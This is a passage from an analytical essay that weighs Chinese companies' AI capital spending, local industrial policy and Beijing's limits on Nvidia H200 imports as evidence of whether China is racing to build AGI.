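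**Moonshot** expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model needs the same amount of computing and nothing else causes delays, doubling the gap means halving the monthly computing, so Moonshot would be getting at least half of its development capacity abroad. This is the best evidence in these tests for a company that is racing but short of chips, and it fits what Moonshot's founder says about AGI. However, the sources were anonymous, and someone close to the company might exaggerate the damage while the Commerce Department is still accepting comments on the rule.

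Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November, is also late, but the new rule can't be the original cause. One person told The Business Times that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the rule could push the release into 2027. A developer that has to wait because it can't copy enough from the leaders looks more like a follower than a company trying to overtake them.

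Rental prices provide a small independent check. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The drop is consistent with Chinese companies having been sizeable customers, but rental prices also fall for other reasons, such as new supply.

### When cash had other uses

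How companies spent money that could have gone to AI is also evidence of their priorities. In July–September 2025, Alibaba spent about 35 billion yuan on its food delivery price war, according to 王, and 31.5 billion on capex. At the time it was already promising to build the infrastructure for superintelligence.

The delivery money came to about $4.9 billion. At the Horinger site's estimated cost, that would have paid for about 62,000 H100e, three-quarters of the site. So a lack of capital did not keep Alibaba's AI spending down that quarter. The company may have had trouble finding enough chips to buy, in which case the delivery war took nothing away from AI. Alibaba was also defending its shopping business, whose profits pay for much of its AI work, so the delivery spending does not necessarily mean that it cared more about delivery than AGI.

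A year later, Alibaba's delivery spending was down to around 10 billion yuan and its capex was up to 50.5 billion:

35 + 31.5 = 66.5 billion yuan in July–September 2025

10 + 50.5 = 60.5 billion yuan in July–September 2026.

The totals are even closer with the lower figure of 30 billion yuan that 王 gives elsewhere in the same article. It looks as if Alibaba had a rough limit on what it would spend on AI and delivery together, and moved money to AI once competition in delivery eased. If so, Alibaba had to choose between the two in 2025 and didn't put AI first. That is moderate evidence that it wasn't in a race at the time, but weaker evidence about its goals now. Better chip supply and higher equipment prices could also explain the rise in capex.

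Tencent had even more cash to spare. In 2024 it spent a net 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments, more than twice its capex, according to the blog Jinduan. The blog accuses the big internet companies of using the export controls as an excuse for their own lack of effort.

That conclusion is too strong, because Alphabet also spent more on share buybacks (about $62 billion) than on capex in 2024, and few people would say that it wasn't trying to lead in AI. Tencent's buybacks do show that it wasn't short of capital. They are also some evidence, though weak, against a race, because a company that wanted AGI but couldn't yet get enough chips would have had a reason to save the money for later.

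### Whether low budgets keep themselves low

Limits can hold down spending long after they loosen. The Reuters column describes one way this can happen, through low prices and thin profits. Jinduan describes another, in which companies build few data centers, so fewer businesses use AI, the next data center earns less, and companies build even fewer.

The size of this effect depends on how much of each yuan comes back. Suppose every yuan of AI spending brings in r yuan of revenue, and companies put a share s of that revenue back into AI. After many rounds, an initial cut reduces spending by

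initial cut ÷ (1 − r × s).

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.6, for example, a chip shortage that directly cuts spending by 10 billion yuan reduces it by about 14 billion in total. Ending the shortage wouldn't restore the full amount at once, because companies would first have to win the customers they had missed. A slow rise in spending after a limit is loosened is therefore weaker evidence of low ambition than it seems.

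In 2026, however, the chain seems to have been too weak to hold spending down. On Rhodium's figures for AI labs' revenue, r is less than 0.08. Even if the companies reinvested all of that revenue, the chain would turn a cut of 10 billion yuan into one of less than 11 billion. (Including revenue from renting out chips would make the effect larger.)

The companies paid for most of the increase with money other than AI revenue. Alibaba sold new shares, ByteDance sought a huge loan and Tencent went into net debt, all while total investment in China was falling, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026). This financing is strong evidence that low AI revenue hadn't kept the largest companies from spending more. It is weak evidence about whether they were pursuing AGI, since managers who expected a boom in cloud sales would have raised money too.

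The chain could still matter later. Jon Peddie Research reports that shares in Alibaba and Tencent fell after the companies disclosed faster capital spending in 2026, because investors worried that the costs would come long before the revenue. Start-ups have no shopping or games business to fund them while they wait for revenue.

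## Whose intent the spending shows in a state-guided economy

Most Chinese AI spending reflects the aims of companies and local officials, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders want. Their priorities are easier to judge from what they have kept companies from buying. As of January 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips. By late August, about 20,000 had reached them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, and Beijing was the main obstacle.

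### From a central plan to a data center

A policy usually starts as a general direction from the Communist Party's leaders. Ministries turn it into targets and rules, and provinces and cities compete to meet them by offering companies land, cheap power and tax breaks. State banks provide loans, state telecom operators build infrastructure, and private companies decide whether to accept the terms.

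At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for overall planning of computing infrastructure and for support through taxes, public spending and government procurement, according to a translation by CSET. Leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong soon held special meetings to show that they were following Xi's instructions. Zhejiang's Party secretary pledged to "build a new computing power system", as Lingua Sinica reports. Such a pledge commits a province to building computing capacity, but not to using it for any particular purpose.

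| Who decides | Levers over AI spending | Usual reasons to want more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders and the State Council | National plans, targets, central funds | Growth, security, self-reliance |
| Ministries and regulators | Energy quotas, procurement rules, approval of chip orders, informal instructions | Meeting the targets for their own field |
| Provinces and cities | Land, electricity prices, tax breaks, compute vouchers | Growth figures, new companies, promotion |
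| State banks and telecom operators | Loans, construction | Carrying out policy without large losses |
| Private companies | Their own budgets | Profit, keeping up with rivals and, for some founders, AGI |

Even the central government has several decision-makers with different concerns. The NDRC approves orders for servers with foreign chips, the internet regulator can tell companies to cancel those orders, and customs can stop shipments at the border. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a policy that has alternated between growth and control since 2017, depending on how leaders see China's economy and technological position. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the arrangement "managed pluralism".

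*China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, finds that local budgets have been tighter since about 2021–22, and that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen. Some levers cost the government nothing, though. An instruction to buy Chinese chips can redirect a lot of private money without appearing in any government budget. In late 2025 ByteDance planned to spend about 85 billion of its 160 billion yuan budget for 2026 on processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *TikTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). By May 2026 it was giving Chinese chips a larger share, partly to heed Beijing's call, as Feng reported. The size of ByteDance's budget is therefore mostly evidence of the company's own intent, though its choice of chips partly reflects Beijing's.

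### Why local governments build so much

*Decoding China’s Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to classify 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. Local governments do roughly 80% of the policymaking, according to Stanford FSI's *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China’s Industrial Policy*, an account of a seminar on the study. But Fang and colleagues find that central policy became broader and stronger from 2013 and that local governments began to follow it more closely.

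How widely a policy spreads gives some indication of where it came from. Luo found in *Landscape of Central-local Dynamics in China's Policy Universe* that a policy that starts in one prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) reaches 3.76 others on average within three years, while one that starts in Beijing reaches 15.74. More than 30 cities were developing AI computing centers by late 2025, which looks like the spread of a central policy. But local governments rewrite central policies heavily. The average similarity Luo measured between central documents and the local ones that followed was only 0.141, where identical texts would score 1. Because of this rewriting, a city's AI data center is poor evidence of what Beijing wants AI for, though it is decent evidence that Beijing has endorsed AI.

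Idle data centers are also poor evidence that Beijing isn't serious about AGI, because China's industrial policy is likely to produce some waste whatever its goal. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) found that top-down industrial policies tend to suit local conditions badly and do less for industrial growth. When local governments choose their own policies, competition among officials distorts which policies spread.

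Officials also have reasons to prefer projects they can count. In March 2026 Jiangsu's governor told the national legislature's annual meeting that the province had more than 1,500 AI companies, 66 large models and the second-largest computing capacity in the country, according to WDEZ. A new data center adds to the capacity a province can report even if few people use it.

City subsidies can inflate AI spending. Suppose a data center costs 1 billion yuan, and a company expects it to earn 850 million over its life after running costs. The company won't build it. If the city adds land and cheap power worth 200 million, the company gains 50 million by building. That adds 1 billion yuan to the AI investment statistics and lets the city report five times as much investment as it gave in help, though nobody had to believe the data center was worth what it cost.

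Some of this spending goes against Xi's stated wishes. In July 2025 he complained that officials always proposed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). He later warned ministers that provinces must not "recklessly rush in all at once", as Tom's Hardware reports. But the central government was also encouraging cities to build somewhat ahead of demand, so a mayor who kept building could reasonably claim to be following policy.

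### Labels, rivals and investors

Companies have a reason to present ordinary projects as whatever the state is funding. According to ChinaTalk, the industry ministry's funding round for AGI also covered the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. A company that wants a grant, cheap land or a quick approval might call a general data center an AI center, or a chatbot project AGI research. There is no good measure of how common this is in AI, but companies have misused state support before. In 2016 the finance ministry found that five electric vehicle manufacturers had wrongly obtained about 1 billion yuan in subsidies, some of it for buses they hadn't built.

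Competition probably influences the large companies more than state guidance does. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes the rivalry among Chinese AI companies as brutal, and notes that American briefings on Chinese AI nearly always mention Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. If ByteDance builds more, Tencent may have to follow to keep its users, whatever its managers think about AGI. Four rising budgets could reflect one company's decision and three responses to it, so treating them as four independent signs of a national goal would be double counting.

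Investors can push spending up to make a profit, whether or not they expect AI companies to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* compares the start-up market to a children's game in which players pass a flower around until a drum stops, because investors hope to sell overvalued AI companies to someone else before the funding dries up. An investor who plans to sell next year only needs to believe that another buyer will appear.

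### Solar panels, electric vehicles and chips

China has had several investment surges in new industries, and the early spending wasn't equally informative in each. Three of them had official goals for 2020:

| Industry | Goal for 2020 | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1.8 gigawatts installed in China (2007 plan) | About 250 gigawatts |
| Electric vehicles | 5 million made and sold in total, including plug-in hybrids (2012 plan) | About 5 million |
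| Semiconductors | 40% of core components and materials made in China (2015 plan) | Factories in China made about 16% of the chips the country used |

**Solar** began largely as a local and private effort. In the 2000s, cities such as Wuxi backed panel makers with land and loans, and the companies sold most of their panels abroad. The central government had a tiny target for solar power at home and did not name new energy a strategic industry until 2010, well after the surge began. Suntech, which Wuxi had backed, was briefly the world's largest panel maker before its main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. But the industry survived, and China now makes most of the world's panels. The early spending was a much better predictor of the industry's size than the official target was, but a poor predictor of which companies would last.

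**Electric vehicles** were a central priority early on. Beijing started a pilot program in 2009 and soon offered buyers up to 60,000 yuan per car. Cities added their own subsidies and often favoured local manufacturers. Sales were disappointing for several years, so anyone judging the program by its first results would have underestimated it. Too many companies then entered the market. Total profits from electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS, which blames competition for government support.

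**Semiconductors** were a priority for the central government, and local governments followed its lead. The central government set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second round of about 204 billion and a third of 344 billion. Inexperienced companies persuaded local governments to back them. HSMC, a Wuhan chipmaker, announced a 128 billion yuan project that collapsed around 2020 without making any commercial chips. Even the central funds fell well short of their goal, because foreign suppliers controlled much of the equipment and knowledge that chipmaking requires.

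The chip fund showed that chips were a priority for the central government, because Beijing kept funding it after bad results. Such long support is unusual. CSIS reports that 34% of industries get state support for only one year and 24.5% for more than a decade. The fund also backed work that a typical city couldn't copy. Local imitation tends to produce many similar projects, often from companies new to the field, soon after a leader has praised the industry.

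By these standards, many of the scattered AI centers of 2023 and 2024 look like local imitation. The national computing network and the support for Chinese AI chips look like central government priorities, but the government could want both without aiming for AGI. Solar also shows that an industry can far outgrow the government's plans for it. Chinese companies could get close to AGI without a central plan to build it, although copying a solar panel is much better understood than building AGI.

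### What Beijing gave up by limiting Nvidia's chips

Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's chips are especially informative about the state's priorities, since they cover chips that Washington was willing to let China have. The main steps were:

- **August 2025.** Authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. The notices stopped short of a ban, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).
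- **September 2025.** The internet regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).
- **November 2025.** News emerged that new data centers with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).
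- **January 2026.** Customs blocked the H200. About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total.
- **May 2026.** Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had shipped, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.
- **July 2026.** Beijing told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
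- **August 2026.** ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

In May, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, blamed Beijing for the lack of sales. He had an interest in doing so, but a January news report carried by LexisNexis also called Beijing's hesitation the main barrier.

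Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia computing power than they could buy. In 2025 they thought a proposed Nvidia chip, the B30A, would be a good deal at about twice the H20's price because it might be up to six times as powerful, according to The Express Tribune (2025). ByteDance was prepared to raise its chip budget if the limits on Nvidia eased.

Nvidia had an estimated 500,000 H200s, made mainly for China, still unsold in August, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips equalled 500,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If ten companies had shared them equally, each could have completed a training run about seven times the size of Kimi K3's in 90 days, at 40% of peak speed:

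50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Hong Kong is only a partial substitute. Engineers on the mainland can use chips there over the network, but the city has about 581 megawatts of data center capacity. If ten companies each put 75,000 H200s there, the processors alone would draw 525 megawatts, at 700 watts each.

The rule for state-funded data centers probably affected frontier developers less, since they do most of their training elsewhere. It could still reach many private projects, because most Chinese data centers have received some state money. Regulators had already put one private company's site in the northwest on hold. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data center projects since 2021, but the total isn't broken down by level of government, so it doesn't measure Beijing's own commitment.

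### Self-reliance before the frontier, or as the way to it

One explanation is that Beijing cares more about making its own chips than about having the best models soon. Giving up half a million training chips is better evidence of this than official statements, though those also support it. The title of the official account of the April 2025 study session mentions self-reliance and practical applications. According to ChinaTalk, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition".

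The other explanation is that leaders want frontier AI and think Chinese chips are the only safe way to get it. Washington has changed its rules so often that an AGI project built on Nvidia chips could lose its supply halfway through. Chinese chipmakers also need customers who will find and fix the problems in their software, but developers were reluctant to leave Nvidia's. At the same session, Xi called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software as the foundation for AI that China controls.

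This second explanation makes sense only if leaders are willing to wait. Shortages of memory and equipment limit Huawei's output, so keeping Nvidia out did little to increase the number of Chinese chips in 2026. The benefits, such as better software and more investment in factories, come years later. A government that expected AGI by 2028, and thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage, would probably have taken the H200s and supported Huawei as well.

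Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a government racing to build AGI within a few years would restrict the chips this tightly 10% of the time, a patient government that wanted AGI eventually would do so 50% of the time, and one with no particular interest in AGI would do so 60% of the time. The restrictions would then cut the odds of a near-term race, compared with no interest, to a sixth of what they were, but would hardly change the odds of patient pursuit compared with no interest. Beijing's choices are thus fairly strong evidence that the central government is not racing to build AGI in the next few years, but they barely help to show whether leaders want AGI in the long run.

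Security is another possible motive. Officials who feared hidden functions in American chips might restrict them whatever they thought about AGI. This motive fits the notices about government work better than the Hong Kong arrangement, because companies there can use the same chips remotely.

The easing in July suggests that Beijing puts some value on frontier models. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers improved. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs, a rule that favours training over serving users. But Beijing allowed at most a tenth of what companies had ordered, and much less had arrived by August.

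America's November rule on remote use provides a new test of Beijing's priorities. Chinese developers that lose rented chips abroad will need more at home, so Beijing's restrictions now hurt them more. If Beijing responded by letting large numbers of H200s into the mainland, that would be good evidence that frontier training had become a higher priority. If it kept the chips out while the leading developers fell further behind, that would strengthen the case that it puts self-reliance first.

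### Signs of a central effort to build AGI

A central AGI effort would probably have to concentrate resources that Chinese companies now compete for. Three visible signs would be hard to explain in other ways:

| Sign | Public evidence up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The state takes chips from other users for one laboratory | None. ByteDance and Tencent received equal batches of H200s |
| The state pays for one very large training site | A cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips exists, but it is far smaller than the largest American sites |
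| The state forces research teams to merge | None. More companies are starting to build models |

Beijing already has much of the administrative authority it would need to concentrate chips in one company. The NDRC reviews orders for servers with Nvidia chips one by one, so it could give the whole allowance to DeepSeek. So far it has used this power to limit the total and to spread the chips among several companies.

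The 100,000-chip cluster comes closest to the second sign. If it is equivalent to roughly 40,000 H100e, as assumed earlier, it has less than 3% of Colossus 2's computing power. The draft plan for a national computing network could fund something much larger, but it is for many sites and many users. A single state-funded site with several hundred thousand H100e, reserved for one developer, would be strong evidence of a change.

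Research teams seem to be multiplying rather than merging. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun developing their own language models. This fits Chinese industrial policy, which CSIS notes tends to support whole sectors and let companies compete. *China's evolving industrial policy for AI* (Chan, Smith and colleagues) likewise describes support for everything from chips to applications. An AGI project modelled on China's nuclear weapons program would have to back only a few teams. Xi has praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms, but ChinaTalk found no sign in early 2025 that he had applied it to AGI.

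DeepSeek would be an obvious choice for such a project, and its founder, Liang, still controls it. He led its first outside funding round himself, which strengthened his hold on the company (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). In October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Z.ai took money from several state-led funds in March 2025, but such investments are common in China and don't by themselves give the state control of the research.

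Beijing could be running a secret AGI effort, and a laboratory with a few thousand chips would be easy to hide. Diverting 100,000 H100e to one laboratory would be much harder to hide, because that is more than a tenth of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Huawei's other customers would probably notice, and some of them are listed companies that have to answer investors' questions about chip supply every quarter.
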